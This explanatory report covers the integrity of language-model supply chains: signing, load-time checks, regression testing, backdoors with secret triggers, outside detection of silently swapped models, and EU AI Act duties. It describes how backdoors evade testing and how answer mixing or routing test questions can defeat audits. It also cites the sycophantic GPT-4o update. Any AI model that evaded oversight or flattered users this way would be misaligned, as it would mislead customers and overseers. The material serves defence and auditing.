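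Unless the release system enforces a review rule, someone can bypass it, as happened with xAI's review process in May 2025. A server that refused any prompt without two recorded approvals would have been harder to bypass. It would still accept a bad change that both reviewers thought was fine, and it might have accepted the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's July posts.

Nobody can review weights by reading them, so the second person has to rely on the data records and test results, and the approval is only as good as those are. The rule also delays emergency repairs, such as OpenAI's late-night change to ChatGPT's system prompt, unless a second person is on call.

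### Signing the model files

When training ends, the supplier can sign the new version so that its servers can recognise it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes a procedure that works like this:

1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration.
2. It lists the hashes in a single file, the manifest.
3. The supplier signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only its signing system holds.
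4. Before using the model, a server checks the signature with the matching public key. It then recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest.

A checksum stored next to the model file gives much less protection than a signature, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum too. To forge a signature, the intruder would need the private key or control of the system that uses it.

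A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and found that attackers could still change the templates that arrange text for the model. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would have blocked the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this. A supplier that runs its own model has less excuse for skipping these steps, since it controls both the signing and the checking.

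The coalition recommends that the supplier sign the model as early as possible. If the supplier waits until publication, an insider could alter the model after training, and the supplier would then sign the altered version. Each later change to the files requires a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that this work accumulates when developers keep fine-tuning and compressing models, some of them larger than a terabyte.

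#### Old versions and missing signatures

A model's signature stays valid after the supplier finds a fault in the model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that an attacker who controls the file store could substitute an older version with a valid signature. For example, if OpenAI had signed its sycophantic model, the signature would have stayed valid after the company withdrew the model. The server therefore has to check who signed the file and whether it is the expected model and version.

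The service also has to refuse to start when a model's signature is missing, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature. Someone with access to the file store could then keep the service from starting by damaging the files. Kliukovkin accepts this risk as better than serving an unverified model. That seems right for an insurer's assistant, though a hospital might want a verified backup ready.

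#### A signed model can still be poisoned

The coalition's signing paper says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If a contractor's examples planted a backdoor, the supplier signs the backdoored model, and every server correctly confirms that the file is genuine. A signed statement can also include test scores, which tells the customer or host that the scores belong to exactly this file, but not whether the tests were any good.

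A developer's signature may not cover the weights that a server runs. Hosts often quantize open-weight models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The quantized file has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't match it. The host can sign its own version, but that signature doesn't show that the host quantized the model faithfully.

The obvious way to check a compressed model is to compress the original again and compare the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could do this with 198 of the most downloaded compressed models on Hugging Face. None came with a record of the build environment, such as the compiler settings, which can change how the computer rounds numbers and so change the file. When they worked out the missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed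 files exactly on one common type of processor. Most of the difficulty came from missing information, which a host could easily record for the models it compresses itself. One compiler setting produced identical files on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

In tests, a statistical comparison that allows for small rounding differences could detect randomly placed changes once they affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but it missed a deliberate edit to one part of the model. A host that wants to verify that a model was compressed faithfully therefore needs an exact match. Even an exact match would prove only that the compressed copy is faithful to the original, which may itself have been poisoned.

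### Checking the weights when a server loads them

A signature protects nothing unless the server checks it, and Kliukovkin reports that enforcing such checks on servers is still a manual job. Cost is not a good reason to skip them. Kliukovkin measured the time needed to download and hash a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights:

| Method | Time | Extra time |
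|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 37 minutes | None |
| Compute the hash during the download | 37 minutes | Less than 0.1% |
| Compute the hash afterwards | 57 minutes | 53% |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing afterwards requires reading the whole file back from disk. The test ran on one rented machine with a fairly slow disk, so the times would differ elsewhere. Kliukovkin did not measure the additional time needed to check the signature, but that time does not grow with the size of the model.

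The bigger limitation is that the server checks the file once and then uses it for days or weeks. An intruder could change the weights in memory a minute after the check, and the result would still show a pass. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The gap can also affect the copy on disk. In the system Kliukovkin studied, the model server can restart without repeating the download step, so it rereads the files without checking them again.

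The supplier can narrow the gap by rechecking the weights while the model runs, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. With a check every hour, a change made at a random moment would last half an hour on average before the next check. If the affected server handled 100,000 requests an hour, 50,000 answers could come from altered weights in that time. Repeated checks take memory bandwidth away from answering customers, and an intruder with full control of the server might falsify the results.

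### Protected hardware

Some processors can protect a running program from the machine's administrators. In a trusted execution environment, the hardware isolates the program's memory from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. It also hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip, which produces an attestation.

A supplier could keep the weights encrypted in storage and release the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. An employee who controlled the server would then have trouble reading the weights or replacing the serving code. KServe, the open-source serving platform that Kliukovkin studied, can already decrypt models inside an attested environment.

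If attestation covers the serving program but not the weights, approved software could load an altered model. Attestation also does not help if the approved software has a security hole or the model was poisoned in training. It might not stop Rowhammer either, since that attack can change memory without permission to write to it.

OWASP says a trusted execution environment "can help to protect model integrity" but gives no measurements. To use one, a supplier needs suitable processors and has to adapt its software, and its engineers lose some ability to inspect a faulty server. The case for using one is strongest when a host runs another company's model, because the model's developer may not trust the host's administrators.

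Someone could still change an answer after it leaves the protected environment and before it reaches the insurer. Encrypting the connection prevents most such tampering. In an Internet-Draft, Sharif proposes also signing each answer together with the model version and configuration that produced it, but this is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard.

### Testing the new version

The integrity checks cannot show whether the new version gives good answers. The supplier can check this with regression tests, which compare the old and new versions' answers to the same questions to find any that have become worse.

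How many questions does it need? Suppose that a share p of test inputs produces bad behaviour. Each test then misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of inputs with bad behaviour | Number of tests | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
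| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |

A supplier needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where p is the share of inputs that cause one. If 3,000 tests find no failures, the supplier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such inputs cause one. A service that answers a million questions a day could still give nearly 1,000 bad answers daily.

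The formula overstates the chance of finding a problem for two reasons. First, it treats the tests as independent draws from the inputs that matter, but a supplier learns little about 3,000 different claims from 3,000 rewordings of one question about a burst pipe. Second, it assumes that the graders, human or automated, recognise every bad answer. If they notice only half, p is effectively halved, and 3,000 tests find a 1-in-1,000 problem 78% of the time instead of 95%. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so running more of them would not have helped.

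Producing 30,000 answers takes little effort compared with judging them. An automated grader can do most of the judging, but the supplier must then test the grader. The supplier also needs to protect the results, because a dishonest insider could promote a bad model by altering its scores. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tamper-proof records of both the test methods and the results.

#### Why a secret trigger defeats the arithmetic

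An attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident. The share of ordinary test inputs that contain it is then zero, so the formula gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0 that at least one of n tests will contain the trigger, however large n is.

A tester has almost no chance of guessing a well-chosen trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token sequences, which would take more than 30,000 years to try at 1,000 tests a second. Even a tester who tries the right trigger may not notice, because a planted promise to pay a claim might appear only when the trigger comes with a question about insurance.

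Backdoors are easier to find when the supplier can test likely triggers, such as other languages and well-known topics. A few hundred questions for each trigger might be enough.

OWASP also describes ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In one, called selective amnesia, engineers first train the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. They then reteach the task with correctly labelled examples. OWASP reports that this can take as little as 0.1% of the original training data and is about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A result on digit recognition doesn't show that a supplier could safely make a large language model forget and relearn its abilities.

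### Releasing gradually and watching the results

Suppose the supplier handles a million requests a day and begins a staged release by sending 1% of them to the new version. If a fault affects 1 request in 1,000, about 10 requests get bad answers that day instead of about 1,000. A staged release reduces the harm even when earlier tests missed the fault, provided someone notices it before the supplier widens the release.

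Small trials are good at finding common faults that annoy users, but they can miss rare ones. If 1 request in 1,000 draws a complaint even when the model is working normally, the supplier expects ten complaints from a trial of 10,000 requests, and the number will often be three higher or lower by chance. A new fault that affected 1 request in 10,000 would add at most one complaint on average, too few to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's trial missed a fault because users liked it. A trial also won't reveal a backdoor if the attacker waits until everyone has the new version before using the trigger.

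A staged release also requires the supplier to run two versions at once, so two policyholders may get different answers to the same question.

Monitoring continues after the full release. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, advises operators to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including gradual changes from data poisoning. The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests that the supplier record which software functions the model's program normally calls, then raise an alarm if it suddenly tries to open files or contact another computer. This could reveal an intruder's code, but it would miss a false promise to pay a claim, because the program uses the same functions to produce false sentences as true ones.

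### Keeping logs and going back to an old version

When something goes wrong, the supplier needs to know which model version answered each request, which prompt and adapter it used, and who changed them. An intruder might try to erase this evidence, so OWASP recommends that programs be able to add to logs of agent memory but not alter existing entries. Detailed logs take up storage, and keeping them forever creates a privacy risk because they may contain policyholders' private messages.

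A rollback is the fastest complete repair for a bad update if the older version is ready to run. In Kliukovkin's measurements, a server that had already stored the 140-gigabyte model could start serving in about 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes if it had to download the model again. Neither figure includes loading the weights into a GPU.

#### Finding a clean version

Rolling back to the previous version doesn't always remove a backdoor. Suppose the supplier trained on a dishonest contractor's examples in March, released further updates in May and July, and discovered the backdoor in August. The July version was probably built from the May version, which was built from the March version, so all three may contain the backdoor. The supplier has to go back to the February version, or to whichever version its records show came before the poisoning. Good scores on ordinary tests don't show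 that a later version is clean, since those tests already missed the backdoor.

This means storing old versions for longer than an attack might go unnoticed, and nobody can know in advance how long that is. The supplier also loses every improvement and security fix made since February unless it can add them back from clean data.

#### What has to go with the weights

Replacing the weights may leave the cause of the problem in place. The supplier also has to deal with anything the poison could return from:

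- The bad ratings and examples, which would otherwise go into the next round of training.
- Any reward model that learned from those ratings, because it could teach the restored model the same behaviour.
- Adapters and compressed copies made from the bad version, as well as checkpoints saved during its training. An adapter made for the bad weights may not work properly with the older ones either.
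- Cached results, and agent memories that contain the bad version's answers.
- Old prompts and configuration files, which a later update could bring back, as happened with Grok in July.

The supplier should take all of these out of service but keep a locked copy for the investigation. It also has to add the bad version to a list of versions that servers won't load, because that version still has a valid signature.

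### What the standards ask for

The UK government wrote its code partly so that ETSI could turn it into an international standard, and the two texts are almost identical. ETSI adopted its version in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Both use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The UK code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it.

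| Safeguard | OWASP | Coalition for Secure AI | UK code and ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data records | Recommended | Recommended, including mixture weights | Required for public training data |
| Data screening | Recommended | Recommended | Required, and again after revisions based on user feedback |
| Approval of changes | Different people write, review and deploy | Two-person review of model code | Not mentioned |
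| Model files | Signatures and checksums | Signatures, with checks at several stages | Hashes required for components given to others; signatures not mentioned |
| Protected hardware | "Can help" | Customers should ask for attestation of the infrastructure | Not mentioned |
| Tests of updates | Recommended | Recommended, with tamper-proof results | Recommended for major updates |
| Recovery | Release tools that support rollback | Plans for responding to model tampering | A tested recovery plan required; a known good state recommended |

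OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI name particular methods and attacks, which makes their guidance more useful to engineers. ETSI's requirements are less specific, but an auditor can more easily check whether a supplier has met them.

It is weakest on the safeguards that matter most for updates. A supplier could meet every requirement without retesting a major update or being able to restore a known good version, because both are only recommendations. Keeping a log of changes to system prompts is also only a recommendation, though it would have been useful in both of Grok's failures. Neither ETSI nor the UK code mentions staged release. The closest they come is advising developers to offer customers interfaces with version numbers and early access to new versions.

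The rule on hashes also does least for customers with the least access to the model. Developers must publish hashes for model components "that are made available to other stakeholders", which helps a cloud company that receives weights from a developer. But if the developer hosts the model itself, the insurer receives only answers, so the developer arguably doesn't have to publish a hash.

### Safeguards against each route

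The following table assumes that the supplier applies each safeguard properly. A dash means that it does little or nothing against that route.

| Safeguard | Changed weights or adapters in storage | Changed weights in memory | Changed serving code or prompts | False documents or agent memories | Bad ratings or training data | Supplier's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data records | – | – | – | Help repair | Help repair | Help repair |
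| Limits on each account | – | – | – | Slow the attacker | Slow the attacker | – |
| Screening | – | – | – | Catches some | Catches some | Catches some |
| Separation of customers | Limits spread | – | – | Limits spread | Limits spread, unless the shared model learns from the data | – |
| Two-person approval | Stops a lone insider | – | Stops a lone insider | – | Stops some insiders | Catches some |
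| Signatures checked at loading | Stop it | – | Stop it if they cover those files | – | – | Stop only the loading of a wrong file |
| Repeated checks while running | Detect it | Detect it after a delay | Detect it if they cover those files | – | – | – |
| Protected hardware | Stops it if attestation covers the weights | Stops most of it | Stops it for attested code | – | – | – |
| Regression tests | – | – | Catch faults in planned changes | – | Catch faults without a secret trigger | Catch what the tests measure |
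| Staged release | – | – | Limits harm from planned changes | – | Limits harm from visible faults | Limits harm from visible faults |
| Monitoring | Catches visible faults | Catches visible faults | Catches visible faults | Catches visible faults | Catches visible faults | Catches visible faults |
| Logs | Help repair | Help repair | Help repair | Help repair | Help repair | Help repair |
| Rollback | Repairs it from a clean copy | Repairs it by reloading | Repairs it from a clean copy | Needs a clean copy of the store | Repairs it if the bad data goes too | Repairs it |

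## Can a customer tell that the model behind a service has changed?

A customer can often detect that a supplier has swapped or compressed a model, because either change slightly alters the answers to almost every question. The customer usually can't tell why the answers changed, and has little chance of finding a backdoor with a secret trigger.

The insurer sees the text of each answer and the version name that the supplier reports. Some suppliers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. If the probability of "yes" falls from 80% to 78%, the log probability shows it at once, while someone reading only the answers would have to ask thousands of times to detect the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the 710 endpoints it tested returned log probabilities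 (an endpoint is one model offered by one supplier).

Customers have to trust the supplier that the version name matches the model they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied nine model developers and found that none lets an outsider check whether the model answering a request is the one the developer tested for safety.

### Comparing old and new answers

The insurer may get different answers to the same question on Monday and Tuesday even if the model hasn't changed. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on what else they are processing. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several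 suppliers' answers to 100 questions at this setting with answers from their own copies of the same models, and never got an exact match.

The insurer therefore has to compare many answers at once. While the service is working well, it asks a fixed set of questions repeatedly and stores the answers as a reference. Later it asks them again and measures how far the new answers differ from the old ones. One such measure, for a single question, is:

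D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two answers from the reference, b and b′ are two new answers, and k measures how similar two answers are. If the model hasn't changed, new answers resemble old ones as much as old ones resemble each other, and D is close to zero.

Suppose the assistant used to answer "yes" 90% of the time and now answers "yes" 60% of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two old answers match with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58. D is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

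To find out whether chance could explain the difference, a program splits all the answers at random into two groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a D as large as the real one, the insurer rejects the hypothesis that the model is the same.

The test can raise a false alarm by rejecting an unchanged model, or miss a change by failing to reject a changed one. At the 5% threshold, about one test in 20 of an unchanged model gives a false alarm, so an insurer that tested every hour could expect about 438 a year. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the test's power, which is the chance of catching a real change, unless the insurer collected more answers.

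### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this approach to language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. In simulations, they asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and collected about ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

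They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Some differed as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no supplier saw the results before publication.

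A failed test doesn't show whether the supplier compressed the model, fine-tuned it or made a mistake in its software. If the insurer rents a closed model, it also lacks the published weights that these researchers could use for comparison, so it has to compare the service's answers with earlier ones. If the model was already poisoned when the insurer collected those earlier answers, the insurer will treat the poisoned model's behaviour as normal.

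### Cheaper tests

Hourly checks of a service need a cheaper method. *Log Probability Tracking* describes one that sends the letter "x", asks for a one-token reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. It averages these over several requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. Such a short prompt can work because fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights, which affects the model's output even on unrelated text. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Adapter training was harder to detect. In one small model, a step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

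*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for services that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

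If the tie is exact, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so testing one prompt three times would produce too many false alarms. The researchers used five prompts with three answers each. An unchanged model would repeat its answer on all five prompts only about once in a thousand tests.

| Test | What the supplier must return | Cost of a year of hourly queries | Score on small changes |
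|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 67% |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 92% |
| Tied prompts | Text, preferably at a temperature of zero | $2.20 | 90% |

The score is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50%. The last row comes from a later study with more models, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

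Both cheap methods found changes in live services. Log probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes at seven suppliers, and none at OpenAI, while monitoring 189 endpoints for more than four months. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The other method flagged eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI confirmed one of these in its public change log: it had redirected requests that named a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

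### What defeats the tests

A supplier can hide a substitution by using the substitute model for only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full model and a compressed copy, and found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the copy. With smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy, well below the median power that Gao and colleagues reported. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder who controlled the routing, could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

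Honest changes cause the opposite problem. Suppliers choose different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default system prompts, and a test sensitive enough to detect poisoning may raise an alarm at any of these. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. It uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each returned answer is:

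z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The program first finds the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3, which may come from another model, and compares that count with the number that honest settings produce.

The new method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time with 200 requests in 13 of 16 cases. Model Equality Testing, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the substitutions in the cases where the company compared the two methods. But with suppliers' default settings, the new method detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when the answers came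 from one host and never when they came from the developer's own platform. It also requires a copy of the weights, so the insurer couldn't use it on a closed model.

A test designed to ignore legitimate changes may still flag some of them. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the only change was to its reasoning effort, the amount of work it does before answering.

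Passing Model Equality Testing is also weak evidence, because the test covers only the questions in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify that a supplier is serving the right model.

### Why a backdoor is harder to find

Compression rounds almost every weight, so it slightly changes the output probabilities for almost any prompt. The insurer can add up many of these small differences until chance is an unlikely explanation. A backdoor may barely affect answers to questions without the trigger, so collecting more of those answers does little to reveal it.

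The insurer might still notice when a poisoned version replaces a clean one. Planting a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, and the cheap tests are sensitive to such changes. But a harmless update would trigger them in much the same way, and some of the suppliers in these studies change their models regularly. A positive test would therefore give the insurer a date to ask about but no reason to suspect poisoning.

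Even a tester who chooses questions cleverly is likely to miss a rare trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a tester who picks each question based on all the earlier answers. If the trigger is hidden at random, so that any given question has probability ε of setting it off, then m questions find it with probability at most mε. For a one-in-a-million trigger, 10,000 questions have at most a 1% chance of finding it. A real attacker may choose a trigger that is easier to guess, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that no efficient test could find through questions alone.

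### When the supplier can't tell either

A supplier has far more information than its customers, but can still take weeks to recognise a fault. In late summer 2025, three faults overlapped in the service that runs Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released from 4 September |
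| A wrong setting made unsuitable tokens likely | 25 August | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A software fault sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. The first was less obvious, but about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there.

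Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual mix of feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers made the first fault much worse. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change. It released the first repair for that fault 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September, it reported in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found all the causes.

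Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. It relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still score well. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware, which made the reports look unrelated.

A rough calculation shows that a fault of the original size can easily be missed. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right. If the supplier asks 1,000 questions, the score will typically vary by about one percentage point by chance. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of those answers is wrong, the score falls by only about 0.7 points. A customer sending 100 test questions would have a 45% chance of never reaching the wrong server.

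Checking the weights would not have revealed the second or third fault, because both arose in the software that picks tokens. Nobody attacked the service, but an intruder who damaged a similarly small share of answers might stay hidden for as long.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the live service, but Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026, after changes that included a lower default reasoning effort and a new instruction in the system prompt to be brief. Anthropic again found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), its staff were using different versions of the tool than the public, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality caused by prompt changes.

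InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 records of Claude Code sessions and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The insurer could analyse its own records similarly, for example by tracking how often the assistant tells people that they are covered. That figure matters to the insurer, but it could also change because people are making different kinds of claims.

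### What version pinning guarantees

Pinning normally means the supplier promises to keep serving the same named weights. This protects the insurer from unexpected updates, including poisoned ones, until the insurer chooses to change versions. But if the pinned version is already poisoned, pinning keeps the insurer on it. Pinning also delays any improvement that comes only with a newer version.

The insurer first has to check that the name always refers to the same version. Many suppliers also offer aliases, which point to whichever version they currently recommend. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers use dated or numbered names, but only five document names that a customer can pin, and only two publish a list of the version each alias points to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases in 19 months.

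Even a fixed name leaves a good deal open:

- **Prompts and filters.** A host may add its own. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface does not.
- **Compression.** Of seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed how many bits it used for each model's weights.
- **Serving software.** The 2025 faults affected Claude versions whose names had not changed.
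- **Retirement.** Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. After such a date the insurer has to move, whether or not it has finished testing the replacement.

Anthropic's promise is broader than most: it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) nevertheless found that behaviour changed under one of these fixed model IDs. One measure of the model's bias fell by half while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The study concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", but it was done from outside the service and could not identify what had changed there.

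The host Replicate names each model version by a hash of its contents, so a customer can record the hash and later request exactly that version. The hash makes an honest host's records much more precise, but a remote customer still has to trust that the host loaded the files it named.

### What attestation could add

Attestation could give the insurer evidence from the hardware in place of the supplier's word. If the supplier ran the model in protected hardware, a check might work like this:

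1. The supplier publishes the hashes of the approved model files and serving software.
2. The insurer's program sends a fresh random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old reply.
3. The processor signs a statement containing that number and the hashes of what it has loaded.
4. The insurer's program checks the signature and compares the hashes. It then sends the policyholder's question over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

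The developer of a closed model could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them. If the hashes also covered the system prompt, filters and settings, the insurer could detect changes that pinning does not prevent.

This protection appears to slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, the protected model produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. With a single request, output fell by 15%. The slowdown might be different for larger models that run across many processors.

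Getting suppliers to offer it is harder. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders need a way to verify the hashes, and that they can know what an approved hash stands for only if the serving software is open source. The insurer would also be trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the supplier's staff.

*DiFR* (2025) proposes a lighter form of cooperation. The supplier shares the random seed, the number that determines the model's "random" choices of tokens, and a trusted party with a copy of the model checks whether the same seed produces nearly the same answer. In tests, this method detected compression to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For a closed model, the developer would have to be willing to give the trusted party the weights.

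Either method could confirm that the insurer is getting the same model that an independent laboratory tested last month, but that model could still contain a backdoor the laboratory missed.

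## What do regulators require of the supplier?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules on model poisoning. Article 15 names data poisoning and model poisoning, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and will not apply before December 2027. A separate duty to secure the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which is the organisation that places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer. A developer that rents out its model is the provider of the model, but often not of the systems that customers build with it. For example, an insurer that builds a tool on a rented model and runs it under its own name is the tool's provider.

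### Which services are high-risk?

The assistant that tells a policyholder whether the kitchen floor is covered is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. For insurance, the Act lists only risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health cover as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives other examples, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery, is also high-risk.

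If the insurer rents the same model for a second tool, which helps price health insurance, it has to meet Article 15 as that tool's provider, even though it can't inspect the model's weights or the servers they run on. The Act applies to the supplier indirectly, by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on information, access and assistance.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision as the reasons.

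The amendments, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempt systems already in service on the relevant date from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A tool built on a frequently updated model might lose this exemption quickly, while one built on a frozen model could keep it for years, even if the model contains a backdoor.

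### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that the article treats threats with unintentional causes as a matter of robustness, under paragraph 4, and deliberate threats as a matter of cybersecurity, under paragraph 5.

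Under paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup plans are one way to achieve this. If the system continues to learn in service, its provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops.

Paragraph 5 requires a system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). The paragraph also lists deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

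#### An intruder changes the live weights

If an intruder steals an engineer's password and replaces the pricing tool's weights, the opening words of paragraph 5 apply because an outsider has altered the tool's outputs. The paragraph's list of attacks fits less well, because it defines model poisoning in terms of components used in training, and these weights were already trained and in service. Nolte and colleagues describe model poisoning more broadly, as manipulation of the trained model. They also read the list as non-exhaustive, so paragraph 5 should cover the intruder's change under either definition.

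The Act distinguishes system vulnerabilities from "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether the weakness would disappear if someone replaced the AI model with a program that follows rules written by people. The stolen password would let the intruder alter that program too, so by that test it is a system vulnerability. Paragraph 5 still requires resilience against it, but the specific measures against poisoning may not apply.

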